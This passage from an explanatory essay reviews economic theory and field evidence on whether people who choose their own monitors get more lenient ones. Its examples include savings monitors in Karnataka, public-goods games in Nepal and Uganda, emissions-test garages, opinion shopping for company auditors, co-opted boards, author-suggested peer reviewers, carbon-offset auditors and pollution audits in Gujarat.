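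Two competing agencies can then serve investors worse than a single one, because an issuer can leave one for the other. Ratings inflation is also more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. A boom makes an auditor who stays silent less likely to be exposed, so more monitors benefit from leniency.

### Finding a certifier that people will believe

An agent who shops for a lenient monitor still needs his audience to take the report seriously. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole examined this constraint in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a technology picks a certifier, such as an industry standards body. Certifiers differ in how much they favour owners over users, and users know which ones are friendly to owners. The owner therefore wants the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the technology.

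In a simple version, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and neither the owner nor the buyers know it in advance. Buyers want an average quality of at least 70. If a certifier approves everything above 20, the approved products have an average quality of 60, which isn't enough. Approving only those above 40 raises the average to exactly 70. The owner has no reason to go to a stricter certifier, because it would only reduce his 60% chance of approval.

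If buyers were more suspicious and wanted an average of 90, the owner would have to pick a certifier that approved only products above 80, and would have a 20% chance of passing. If buyers trusted the brand and wanted an average of only 55, he could use a certifier that approved anything above 10. Owners with weaker reputations therefore choose tougher certifiers. This reverses the pattern in the signalling example, where careful agents chose the strict monitor because they already knew they were careful.

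Simunic and Stein note that a company happy with its local accountant will often switch to a well-known national firm when it first sells shares to the public. New investors know little about the company, so it may sensibly choose an auditor whose name they recognise. People usually attribute the switch instead to pressure from the underwriters, the banks that help to sell the shares.

However, self-chosen monitors are only as strict as the audience demands. A car owner choosing an MOT garage has nobody to persuade, because the test is simply a legal requirement. Even well-informed buyers care only about their own interests. A polluting factory's customers may not mind a lax environmental auditor, even though its neighbours may want a strict one.

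### Bias without intent

The monitors discussed so far were either honest or knowingly lenient. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, 2006) argues that many auditors believe they are being objective even though their interest in pleasing the client affects how they read the evidence. The paper calls this *moral seduction*, because the pressure builds up gradually and the auditor may never notice having given in to it.

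Auditors have plenty of room to favour their clients. An auditor has to judge, for instance, whether a customer who is six months late will ever pay, and there may be good arguments on both sides. An auditor who wants the client to be right can accept the client's argument with a clear conscience. If the client takes a slightly bolder position the next year, objecting is awkward because it suggests that last year's approval was a mistake.

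In experiments that Moore and Bazerman ran with other colleagues, people played advisers to the buyer or the seller of a company and estimated what it was worth. The seller's advisers gave higher figures than the buyer's, even when they estimated in private and earned more for being accurate. This suggests they had partly convinced themselves. But valuing a company in an experiment is much simpler than auditing one, and real auditors have training and professional standards that might limit the effect.

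Unconscious bias reduces a monitor's ability to detect violations more than its willingness to report them. The monitor reports every violation it recognises but misses some. Rewards for reporting help little, because the monitor doesn't think it has anything to report. Liability also works poorly, because an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts are sound doesn't expect anyone to find problems with them. Liability may still push audit firms to have the work reviewed by a second partner, who might be less attached to the client.

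Even a moderate bias matters when the agent can also try several monitors. If each fire inspector unconsciously added 5 points to the hotel's score, the hotel's chance of passing a single inspection would rise from 16% to 31%, and its chance of passing at least one of five would be 84%.

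## What happened when people in field experiments chose their own monitors?

A villager choosing a savings monitor might pick an influential neighbour, who would help her prove that she is responsible, or a quiet one, who would hardly mention it if she failed. Breza and Chandrasekhar let savers choose their monitors in 30 Karnataka villages and assigned monitors at random in another 30, so the two groups can be compared directly.

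### How the savings experiment worked

The researchers approached randomly selected villagers, and 57% of them came to a village meeting to join, for a total of about 1,300 savers. These savers tended to be poorer than their neighbours and were more likely to belong to savings clubs. Each saver set her six-month goal before learning whether she would have a monitor and whether savers in her village could choose their own. But she knew that both were possible, so anyone who dreaded having a monitor could stay at home.

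Every saver got help opening a bank or post-office account. A surveyor then visited her every two weeks, checked the balance in her passbook and reminded her of her goal. A lottery within each village decided which savers also had a monitor. For those savers, the surveyor then went to the monitor's home and showed her the saver's balance and transactions.

The monitor didn't have to detect anything, because bank and post-office staff stamped every entry in the passbook, so a saver couldn't fake her balance, and the surveyor delivered the figures. A lenient monitor could help a failing saver only by keeping the news to herself. The researchers also gave monitors a small stake in the saver's success by paying them 50 rupees (about $1) if the saver reached half her goal and another 150 if she reached all of it. A bad choice of monitor could do much less damage here than in an audit, where the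 monitor has to find the problem as well as report it.

In the villages where savers chose their own monitors, each monitor could serve only one saver, but more monitors than savers turned up, so even the last saver to choose had several options.

### Why a well-connected monitor might work

Breza and Chandrasekhar's model assumes that some villagers are responsible and others aren't, and that saving takes more effort for the irresponsible ones. People who hear that a saver did well will treat her better later, perhaps by offering her a job or a loan. Let $q$ be the number of people she will deal with in future who have heard how she did. Let $\Delta$ be what she gains from each of them if they think she is responsible, and $c$ what saving costs her. She saves if

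$$q \times \Delta > c.$$

Suppose villagers value their reputation at 10 for each relevant person who hears that they saved, and the burden of saving is 60 for a responsible villager and 200 for an irresponsible one. The responsible villager saves if more than 6 relevant people will hear about it, while the irresponsible one needs more than 20. If the best monitor reaches only 15, irresponsible villagers never save, and responsible ones save only if their monitor reaches more than 6.

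Two features of the monitor determine $q$. For a saver $i$ and a monitor $j$ in a village of $n$ people, the model gives

$$q_{ij} = n \times \mathrm{cov}(p_i, p_j) + \frac{1}{n} C_i C_j.$$

$C_i$ and $C_j$ measure how *central* the saver and the monitor are, meaning how well their direct and indirect contacts connect them to the rest of the village. The lists $p_i$ and $p_j$ give each one's chances of meeting every other villager, and their covariance is high when the two tend to meet the same people. A saver therefore has the most to gain or lose from a monitor who is well connected or who tends to meet the same people she does.

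The signalling argument for strict monitors works only if other people can tell which monitors are strict, and villagers seem able to. Breza and Chandrasekhar described the experiment to 128 people in eight other villages and named two possible monitors, one average and one well connected, without mentioning the difference. Sixty-three percent expected a neighbour to save more under the well-connected monitor, and 21% expected more saving under the average one.

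### What assigned monitors achieved

In the villages where savers couldn't choose their monitors, savers with a monitor saved 36% more in total than savers without one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from about 5% to 76%. About 14% of savers with a monitor reached their goal, compared with 7% of those without one.

The detailed results fit the reputation model well. A monitor who was one standard deviation more central in the village's social network raised savings by about 17%, and one who was two steps from the saver instead of three raised them by about 20%. More than 60% of monitors said they had talked to others about the saver's progress. Fifteen months after the savings period, surveyed villagers were more likely to have an opinion of a saver that matched her results if her monitor had been well connected.

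The results count against a rival explanation, that monitors nagged their savers to earn a bonus. If they had, savers with monitors should have ended up just above half their goal, where the first payment began, but they didn't. Among savers who finished within 50 rupees of that mark, 90% of those without a monitor had reached it, compared with about 64% of those with an assigned one, though these groups are small.

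### Who picked whom

*Supplement to “Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment”* (Breza and Chandrasekhar, 2019) extends the model to savers who choose their own monitors. Responsible savers want a well-connected monitor, because they plan to save and want people to know. Irresponsible savers plan to save little, so they want an obscure monitor. Irresponsible villagers who are themselves well connected stay out of the experiment, because they would keep running into people who had heard of their failure to save.

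In this model, choice increases saving. Suppose there are 12 savers, 8 of them responsible, and 12 monitors, 6 of them well connected. Responsible savers save only if their monitor is well connected, and irresponsible savers don't save whoever monitors them. A lottery gives about 4 of the well-connected monitors to responsible savers and wastes the other 2 on irresponsible ones, so about 4 people save. If the savers choose, the irresponsible ones take obscure monitors, which leaves all 6 well-connected monitors for responsible savers, and 6 people save.

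The result depends on which savers a strict monitor can influence. Suppose instead that responsible villagers save under any monitor and irresponsible ones save only under a well-connected one. If monitors are assigned by lottery, the 8 responsible villagers and about 2 of the others save. If villagers choose their own monitors, only the 8 save. Regulators often face something like this second case, because the firms most tempted to cheat are the ones whose behaviour a strict monitor would change.

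Savers' choices support the model only weakly. Well-connected savers picked better-connected monitors than other savers did (p = 0.06). Among well-connected savers, the first five to choose got monitors who were about a third of a standard deviation more central than those of later choosers. Among poorly connected savers, choosing early made little difference, which makes sense if some of them wanted an obscure monitor. The researchers couldn't observe who was irresponsible, so they couldn't check directly whether irresponsible savers avoided influential monitors.

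Savers also cared about things that aren't in the model. One villager told the researchers, "I would like to choose the important person except if there are close friends."

Something besides the monitors' connections seems to have affected savings. Well-connected savers who chose sixth to tenth saved about 42% less than those who chose in the first five. Judging by the results from the other villages, and assuming the same scale for centrality, the difference in their monitors' connections should have reduced their savings by only about 6%. Early choosers may have got monitors who suited them in ways nobody measured. Chance probably played a part too, since poorly connected savers who chose sixth to tenth saved more than twice as much as those who chose in the first five, though their monitors were no better connected.

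### How the choosers fared

Breza and Chandrasekhar then compared savers across all 60 villages. The figures below are relative to savers without a monitor in the villages where savers could not choose their monitors.

| Savers | Total savings | Chance of reaching the goal | Savings in the account the monitor saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned monitor | +33% | +6.3 points | +302 rupees |
| Chosen monitor | +30% | +5.7 points | +455 rupees |
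| No monitor, village with choice | +46% | −0.5 points | +253 rupees |

The second row adds two estimates from a regression on the logarithm of savings. Living in a village with choice was associated with log savings that were 0.376 higher, and having a chosen monitor there with log savings that were 0.115 lower. The sum is 0.261, and $e^{0.261}$ is 1.298, so savings were 29.8% higher.

Savers with chosen monitors did about as well as those with assigned ones. The difference in total savings had a p-value of 0.87, so if the two kinds of monitor worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large 87% of the time. This is far from proof that they worked equally well, because the same figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 27% less saving under chosen monitors to 30% more.

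It is also unclear whether chosen monitors raised total savings. The 29.8% gain has a p-value of 0.16, so a gain that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Within the villages that allowed choice, savers who had picked a monitor saved an estimated 13% less than neighbours who had none, with a 90% interval from 33% less to 13% more.

Breza and Chandrasekhar hadn't expected the unmonitored savers in these villages to do so well. Their best guess is that letting savers choose their monitors got people talking about saving. Savers ran into chosen monitors 5.1 times every two weeks, compared with 4.0 times for assigned ones, and friends may have overheard the conversations. In the villages without choice, an unmonitored saver saved about 41% more for each friend who had been given a monitor, though this estimate comes from only 123 people (p = 0.08).

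Luck could also explain the increase. The researchers assigned choice to whole villages, so they were comparing 30 villages with 30 others, and the villages with choice may have happened to contain better savers. If overheard conversations raised savings by 46%, one might expect a few more of the unmonitored savers to reach their goals, but no more of them did.

If choice helped everyone in the village, comparing neighbours understates the effect of chosen monitors, but if the villages differed by chance, comparing across villages overstates it.

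Total savings may be the wrong measure here, because monitors couldn't see most of the money. The average unmonitored saver in the villages without choice had 361 rupees in the account covered by the experiment and 8,530 elsewhere. Whether savers reached their goal is closer to what monitors were meant to enforce, and the evidence for chosen monitors is better on that measure. In villages with choice, savers with a monitor were 5.8 percentage points more likely to reach their goal than those without one (90% interval about 2 to 10 points). A lottery decided which of these savers got a monitor, so differences between villages can't explain the gap.

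The evidence on savings in the account itself is less decisive. Savers with chosen monitors had 455 rupees more than unmonitored savers in the other villages (p = 0.006), but only about 195 rupees more than their own neighbours, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people with chosen monitors reached their goals more often, but no reliable evidence that they saved more overall.

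### Voting for a monitor in Nepal

Letting people choose a monitor can matter in two ways. They may pick different people from those a lottery would pick, and making the choice may itself change how they behave, even if the monitor is the same. The Karnataka results combine these effects. Iacobelli and Singh (2022), in *Endogenous Institutions*, separated them in an experiment with 503 women in 19 Nepali villages.

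The women played a game in groups of three. Each had tokens worth 100 rupees and decided how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters increased the pot by half and shared it equally, so each rupee a woman put in paid half a rupee to everyone in the group, including her. If all three gave everything, each would end up with 150 rupees, but a woman who cared only about her own earnings would give nothing.

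Each woman played in a close-knit group of friends or friends of friends, and in a distant group whose members were on average more than four steps apart in the village's social network. Players could see who was in their group but not what the others gave. A monitor could, because each player had tokens of a different colour. She couldn't fine anyone, but she could talk afterwards about what each player had given.

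Before playing, each woman voted privately for a well-connected monitor, a poorly connected one or none. The same two women were the possible monitors for the whole village. Anyone who voted for a monitor paid a fee, whatever the outcome. The fee is 20 rupees in the paper but 10 in the experimenters' script. The group then played once under the option it had elected and once under an option drawn at random, in random order. The women learned the result of the vote only just before the round in which it applied.

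About half the votes were for no monitor. In distant groups, 39% of women voted for the well-connected monitor, compared with 32% in close-knit groups. Iacobelli and Singh describe close-knit groups as 40 percentage points less likely to choose a monitor, but that figure is a regression coefficient measured in log-odds, and the actual gap is about 7 points. The poorly connected monitor got about 13% of the vote in both kinds of group.

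When the experimenters imposed the well-connected monitor on distant groups, the average contribution rose from about 47 rupees to 54 (p = 0.014). The rise in close-knit groups, from about 54 to 58, could be due to chance. Iacobelli and Singh conclude that voting for a monitor was worthwhile in distant groups, but the financial gain doesn't seem to have covered the fee. If all three women give 7 rupees more, each gets back 10.5 and gains 3.5, which is less than either version of the fee. The voters may have overestimated a monitor's effect, or disliked letting others get away with giving nothing.

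### The effect of having chosen

Groups that reject a monitor may be more trusting to begin with than groups that elect one, so comparing the two would be misleading. Iacobelli and Singh instead looked at groups whose vote happened to match the random draw. These groups played twice under the same option, once because they had elected it and once because the experimenters had imposed it.

| Group | Option in both rounds | Change in contribution when elected |
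|---|---|---|
| Distant | No monitor | about +9 rupees (22%) |
| Distant | Well-connected monitor | about +5 rupees (8.6%) |
| Close-knit | No monitor | about −1 rupee |
| Close-knit | Well-connected monitor | about −4 rupees |

The largest gain came from groups that had elected to have no monitor. The 8.6% gain under a well-connected monitor is less certain. It is based on 52 women, and Iacobelli and Singh report that it is significant at the 5% level in their regression but not when they compare simple averages. Neither change in the close-knit groups was statistically significant.

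Their explanation is that a vote reveals what the others are like. In their model, cooperative players vote against a monitor and uncooperative ones vote for one. Suppose a woman thinks each stranger in her group has a 40% chance of being cooperative. If she voted against a monitor and the group elected none, at least one of the other two must have voted the same way. The chance that either particular stranger is cooperative rises to

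$$\frac{0.4}{1 - 0.6^2} = 62.5\%.$$

If she voted for a monitor and lost, both of the others must be cooperative. Either way, she has more reason to give. If the others were close friends whom she already thought 90% likely to cooperate, the same result would raise her estimate only to about 91%, which could explain why close-knit groups didn't respond.

The order of the rounds supports this explanation. Distant groups that elected no monitor gave about 11 rupees more on average across both rounds if they played the elected round first. The good news from the vote seems to have carried over into the round where the experimenters chose.

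The explanation fits the votes for a monitor less well. In the example, a woman who voted for a monitor and won learns that at least one of the others also did, and the chance that a given stranger is cooperative falls from 40% to about 29%. That should make her less generous. If the 8.6% gain is real, it probably has another cause. For example, people may be more willing to go along with a decision their group made itself. Iacobelli and Singh borrowed their method from Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, who found in 2010 that a policy increased cooperation more when the players had voted for it than when someone imposed it.

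The Nepal results are therefore better evidence for letting groups vote on their rules than for letting them choose their monitors. The benefit also seems to depend on having several people who can learn from one another's votes, whereas a company that picks its own auditor in private gives its competitors no such information.

### Elected monitors in Uganda and Ethiopia

Unlike the Nepali monitor, who could only gossip, the monitors in Baldassarri and Grossman's *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011) could punish. Baldassarri and Grossman recruited 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives to play a similar game, in which each player did best by keeping everything while the others contributed (F1000, *Legitimate authority?*, 2011). Some groups elected a monitor and others were assigned one at random. They found that the farmers responded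 more to an elected monitor, which they attribute to the legitimacy that an election gives her.

An election can also change who gets the job. The Ugandan farmers may have voted for people who were fairer or more respected than the average member, and they might have obeyed those people just as readily if a lottery had picked them. The Ugandan result is therefore better evidence that electing a monitor works than of why it works. The Nepal comparison avoids this problem because the monitor was the same woman in both rounds.

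The farmers already belonged to cooperatives with their own leaders, so researchers could also study cooperation outside the game. Grossman and Baldassarri's *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* combined the experiment with observations of 1,541 farmers in their own communities. According to Washington Monthly, members also cooperated more in real life when they saw their organisation's leaders as legitimate. This is a correlation, and cause could run the other way, since farmers may approve of their leaders because the cooperative is doing well.

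In *To Serve the Community or Oneself*, Barr, Lindelow and Serneels (2003) had Ethiopian nursing students play a game to study embezzlement by public servants and the effort of the monitors who were supposed to catch it. One player provided a service and could take resources meant for its recipients, while another monitored the provider. Providers behaved better when the recipients elected the monitor and when their own effort was easier to observe. Higher pay for providers made little clear difference to their conduct.

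The elected monitors were also more vigilant. The Karnataka experiment couldn't have produced this gain in detection because the surveyor did all the checking there. But the effect may depend on what people are used to. When the researchers presented the game as being about public health care, students with more experience of Ethiopia's public health system did worse, both as providers and as monitors.

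In Ethiopia, the voters were the people the provider might steal from, so they were principals and the monitor they chose counts as an assigned one. The experiment is evidence for letting the victims of misconduct choose the monitor. In Uganda, the farmers were both principals and agents, since each contributed to the pot and lost out when others didn't contribute.

### What the choosers stood to gain

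The people who chose monitors in these experiments mostly wanted the monitoring to work. The Karnataka savers had set their own goals, most often to prepare for emergencies and unexpected expenses, and they kept the money they saved. A saver who picked a useless monitor would mainly have hurt herself.

The players in Nepal and Uganda had a more selfish reason to want a good monitor, which was to make the other players contribute. Suppose a strict monitor in the Nepali game makes each player she watches give 40 rupees more. If she watches all three players, the pot grows by 120 rupees, the experimenters raise that to 180, and each player gets back 60, a gain of 20. If each player instead picks a monitor for herself alone, a player who chooses the strict one gives 40 more and gets back only 20. She loses 20 rupees, while the other two gain 20 each. A player could therefore sensibly vote for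 a strict monitor for the group but choose a lenient one for herself.

Before the experiment in Gujarat, factories there hired their own pollution auditors, like the woman choosing for herself. A factory's owner pays to cut its emissions, and most of the benefit goes to the neighbours.

The monitors' incentives were different too. In Nepal a monitor earned 250 rupees whatever she saw, and in Karnataka she earned more if the saver succeeded. Neither monitor relied on the people she watched for her fee or hoped they would rehire her, so she could not lose a client by telling the truth.

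## Do audited parties seek out lenient monitors in existing markets?

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing an emissions test made car owners in New York State 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Auditors can lose clients in the same way, and company directors often owe their seats to the chief executive they supervise. Researchers have looked for signs that these monitors are lenient toward the people who choose them.

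Nobody randomised the choice of monitor in these markets, so the evidence is harder to interpret than that from the village experiments. Agents who pick different monitors usually differ in other ways too, so a favourable report may be correct rather than lenient. Suppose one garage passes 95% of cars and another passes 85%. The first may be more lenient, but the garages could both be accurate if 5% of the first garage's cars are faulty and 15% of the second's are.

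### Emissions tests

New York licenses private garages to test cars and sets the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study. A garage can't attract drivers by charging less for the test, and it makes most of its money from repairs and servicing, which can cost a driver more than $2,000 a year. Failing a car might bring in some repair work, but the driver can go to another garage for the retest. The state also gives a one-year waiver to a car that still fails after $450 of repairs.

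Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each garage and compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and area. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that slightly more than one failure in a hundred became a pass. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had had a competitor nearby.

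They also found signs of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase these codes just before the test. Erasing them also resets several indicators, which recover only after the car has been driven for a while. The state allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to have two unset indicators but newer cars only one, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Part of this difference may not come from cheating, since older cars fail more often and their pass rate has more room to change.

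Garages were most lenient where they had the most to gain. An extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.07 points at established garages and by about 0.29 points at garages in their first year, which were still looking for customers. Competition had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues also identified 442 garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's or a university's. These garages have no customers to lose, so competitors shouldn't make them more lenient, and they didn't. But their pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional garage nearby, a change about nine times as large as the rise at ordinary garages. Something besides competition seems to vary with location, perhaps how heavily city vehicles are used, and it could affect ordinary garages too. The researchers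 warn that they can't be sure competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

The pattern across types of car and garage is still hard to explain unless garages are sometimes lenient, but it is better evidence about how garages behave than about how drivers choose. A driver who leaves after failing a test may be looking for a lenient garage, or he may just be annoyed. In both cases the strict garage loses business, which puts pressure on all garages to be lenient even if drivers don't know which ones are.

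### What the old auditor would have said

Early American studies suggested that companies gain nothing by changing auditors to get a better report. Researchers compared the last opinion from the old auditor with the first from the new one and found no general improvement. Lennox thought this was the wrong comparison, so he tested British companies differently in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000).

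The effect of switching auditors is the difference between the opinion a company received and the one it would have received that year if it had made the opposite decision. Comparing this year's opinions with last year's can hide that effect when companies' finances are changing. For example, suppose 100 companies have worsening finances and 20 of them received an unfavourable opinion last year. This year all 100 change auditors, and 45 receive one. If their old auditors would have given unfavourable opinions to 60, switching reduced the number of unfavourable opinions by 15, even though the total rose from last year.

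Nobody can observe that opinion, so Lennox estimated it. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the same method to American companies. He began with a statistical model of how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new. The model lets new and existing auditors react differently to the same finances. He then used it to predict two probabilities for every company, whatever it had actually done: $p_{\text{old}}$, the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor, and $p_{\text{new}}$, the chance if it hired another. The potential gain from switching is

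$$p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}.$$

If companies shop for opinions, those with more to gain from changing auditors should be more likely to dismiss theirs. Lennox found this in Britain and again in the United States, where companies have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. The American data covered 828 dismissals and 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor between 1996 and 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. That is less than 1% of the more than 19,000 audit opinions, but equal to about a tenth of the number of unfavourable opinions, which was 1,321.

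Other details make the estimate more believable. The suspicious dismissals came later in the reporting period, when a company has a better idea of what its auditor will say. Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals, and independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out.

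The method's main weakness is that a company knows things about itself that aren't in its published figures. A company that has just won a large contract might change auditors for an unrelated reason and then receive a clean opinion because of the contract. If many of the companies that switched were like this, the model would count the effect of their good prospects as leniency among new auditors.

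A new auditor can also be lenient unintentionally. Lennox (1998), in *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, studied British companies from 1987 to 1994 and concluded that managers switched auditors to avoid bankruptcy warnings. He also found that switching made audit reports less accurate, because the new auditors knew less about the company than their predecessors. A company can therefore benefit from a new auditor that detects fewer problems, even if that auditor reports everything it finds.

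Some companies that shop for a better audit opinion may deserve it. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) applied Lennox's approach to American companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another between 2000 and 2017. These companies successfully avoided "going concern" opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. But successful shopping was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy, which tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms. Successful shoppers also later reported higher-quality earnings than companies that didn't shop successfully. Many successful shoppers were therefore probably avoiding a mistaken warning.

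Later studies in other countries found that companies shopped successfully for audit opinions through different kinds of switch. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used Lennox's method on Spanish companies and found successful shopping between audit firms, but not between partners within a firm. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found it between partners in China, where companies influenced which partner their audit firm put in charge. A rule that stops companies from changing firms might therefore achieve little if they can still ask for a different partner.

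### Directors and the chief executives who appoint them

Shareholders rely on a company's board to monitor the chief executive, but the chief executive often has a say in who joins it. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors *co-opted* if they were appointed after the current chief executive took office. They studied about 1,500 listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted, although 69% met the usual definition of independence, which excludes employees and people with other ties to the company.

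Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. When the share of directors appointed since the chief executive took office was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average, this link was about two-thirds weaker and the chief executive's pay was about 7% higher, or roughly $345,000 a year. Formal independence made little difference, since monitoring on these measures was stronger at companies with more independent directors who were there before the chief executive and weaker at those with more independent directors appointed afterwards.

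The researchers couldn't see who had been dismissed, so they counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. Some must have left for better jobs, and those departures wouldn't follow bad results. If such departures are more common later in a chief executive's tenure, when more of the board is co-opted, they could weaken the link between bad results and departures even if every director is doing the job properly. Coles and colleagues tried to deal with problems like this by removing the part of co-option that length of service explains. The result mostly survived, but in one version it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.195).

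A chief executive's ability could also explain both the friendly board and the job security. In Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's 1998 bargaining model, a chief executive who has proved his ability is hard to replace, and he uses this to win a less independent board. Two companies might both have a bad year. One has a chief executive who has had ten good years and helped choose most of her directors. The other has a newcomer who inherited his board. The first board may keep its chief executive because it reasonably blames bad luck, while the second has less reason to do so. A researcher who sees only the share prices and appointment dates would conclude that co-option had made the first board lenient.

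A change in stock exchange rules helps to separate these explanations. In 2002 the two main American exchanges proposed requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive. Co-option therefore rose for a reason that had little to do with the chief executive's record.

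Coles and colleagues found that this increase in co-option still raised pay (t = 3.3). They found less certain evidence that it weakened the link between bad results and departures (t = 1.7), and no clear effect on investment. Other reforms arrived at about the same time, and the researchers could remove their influence only by assuming that they affected companies equally, whether or not those companies already met the rule. The rule change is the best evidence that co-option itself makes boards more generous, though the evidence is much stronger for pay than for dismissals.

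It is also hard to say how much shareholders lose from a friendly board. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that companies with such boards innovate more, and suggests that managers take more risks when a failed project is less likely to cost them their jobs. By contrast, Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, find that co-opted directors help managers block takeovers and arrange higher pay, and that the company's financial performance suffers.

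### Reviewers whom authors suggest

Scientific journals offer a cleaner comparison because an editor can send the same paper to several reviewers. The editor is the principal, the author is the agent, and the reviewers are monitors. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, and authors have a reason to name people who will like the paper.

Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006) tested this at ten biomedical journals in *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication Between Peer Reviewers Suggested by Authors or by Editors*. Editors picked reviewers in their usual way, and the journals' staff then requested extra reviews from people the authors had suggested. The researchers scored the quality of the resulting 788 reviews of 329 papers and separately recorded whether each reviewer recommended publication.

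Reviewers suggested by authors and those chosen by editors wrote reviews of about the same quality, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). But the odds of recommending acceptance were about 1.6 times as high for author-suggested reviewers. If an editor's reviewer had a 30% chance of recommending acceptance, an author's reviewer would have about a 41% chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.02 to 2.66, so the real difference could be very small or much larger.

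Of the designs described here, comparing two reviewers of the same paper best controls for differences between agents. Authors who suggest sympathetic reviewers may write better or worse papers than other authors, but that can't explain why the two reviewers disagree. Using this design for emissions tests would mean sending each car to a garage the driver chose and then to one the state chose. For company audits, it would mean paying two firms to audit the same accounts, which is too expensive to do often.

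The study also separates the effect of choosing a monitor from the effect of paying one. Authors don't pay their reviewers and usually have no future business to offer them, so the extra generosity probably comes from authors choosing people they know and like. Garages and auditors also have a financial reason to be lenient, because the customer pays them.

The comparison doesn't show which reviewers were right. Reviewers suggested by an author may know the subject unusually well and see merit that a more distant reviewer misses. When the two kinds of reviewer disagreed about a paper, the journal's final decision matched the recommendation of the author's reviewer about half the time. Editors might have overruled the authors' reviewers more often if those reviewers had been badly biased, but the editors had read the reviews before deciding, so their decisions aren't an independent measure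 of a paper's quality.

The quality scores are also only a rough guide to how well reviewers detect errors. They reflect how thoroughly a reviewer discussed things like a paper's methods and originality, and a thorough reviewer can still miss a serious error. A better test would plant known errors in papers and count how many each kind of reviewer found and how many they thought serious enough to prevent publication.

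### Carbon offsets

Lenient monitors are even harder to tell from correct ones in the market for carbon offsets. A project developer might protect a forest and sell credits for the carbon this keeps out of the air. The registries that issue credits require an outside auditor to verify the developer's claims, and the developer usually picks and pays the auditor. In *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that auditors in this position can't be relied on to stop developers from exaggerating.

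Many studies have found carbon offsets with exaggerated benefits, but this is weak evidence that developers shop for lenient auditors. Suppose a developer predicts that loggers would clear 10,000 hectares of forest without the project. With the project, they clear 2,000, so the developer claims credit for saving 8,000. If similar unprotected forests suggest that loggers would have cleared only 4,000, the project saved 2,000 hectares, a quarter of what the developer claimed.

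An auditor can check the 2,000 cleared hectares with satellite images, but nobody can measure how much would have been cleared without the project. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer followed the registry's rules for predicting it. If those rules allow a prediction of 10,000 hectares, an honest auditor will approve the claim, whether the developer chose the auditor or the registry picked one at random.

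Almost every developer picks its own auditor, so researchers have few assigned auditors to compare with self-selected ones. A registry could create that comparison by choosing auditors to recheck a random sample of projects and publishing both sets of results. Any difference between the two reports on a project would measure the leniency of the developer's auditor separately from the weakness of the rules.

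## What happened in Gujarat when auditors were assigned to factories?

Economists made much the same comparison for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept hiring their own auditors, while the rest were randomly assigned auditors. The researchers also had pollution independently remeasured at a sample of plants in both groups to check the auditors' readings.

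### The old system

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. In response, the Gujarat High Court required highly polluting plants to send a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Each plant that Duflo and colleagues studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to both the plant and the board.

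The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed four qualified members and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and cancel that auditor's reports on other plants.

Audit prices suggest that these safeguards failed. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the experiment, cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Selling first audits at a loss to win clients, as in DeAngelo's theory, can't explain an average price so far below cost.

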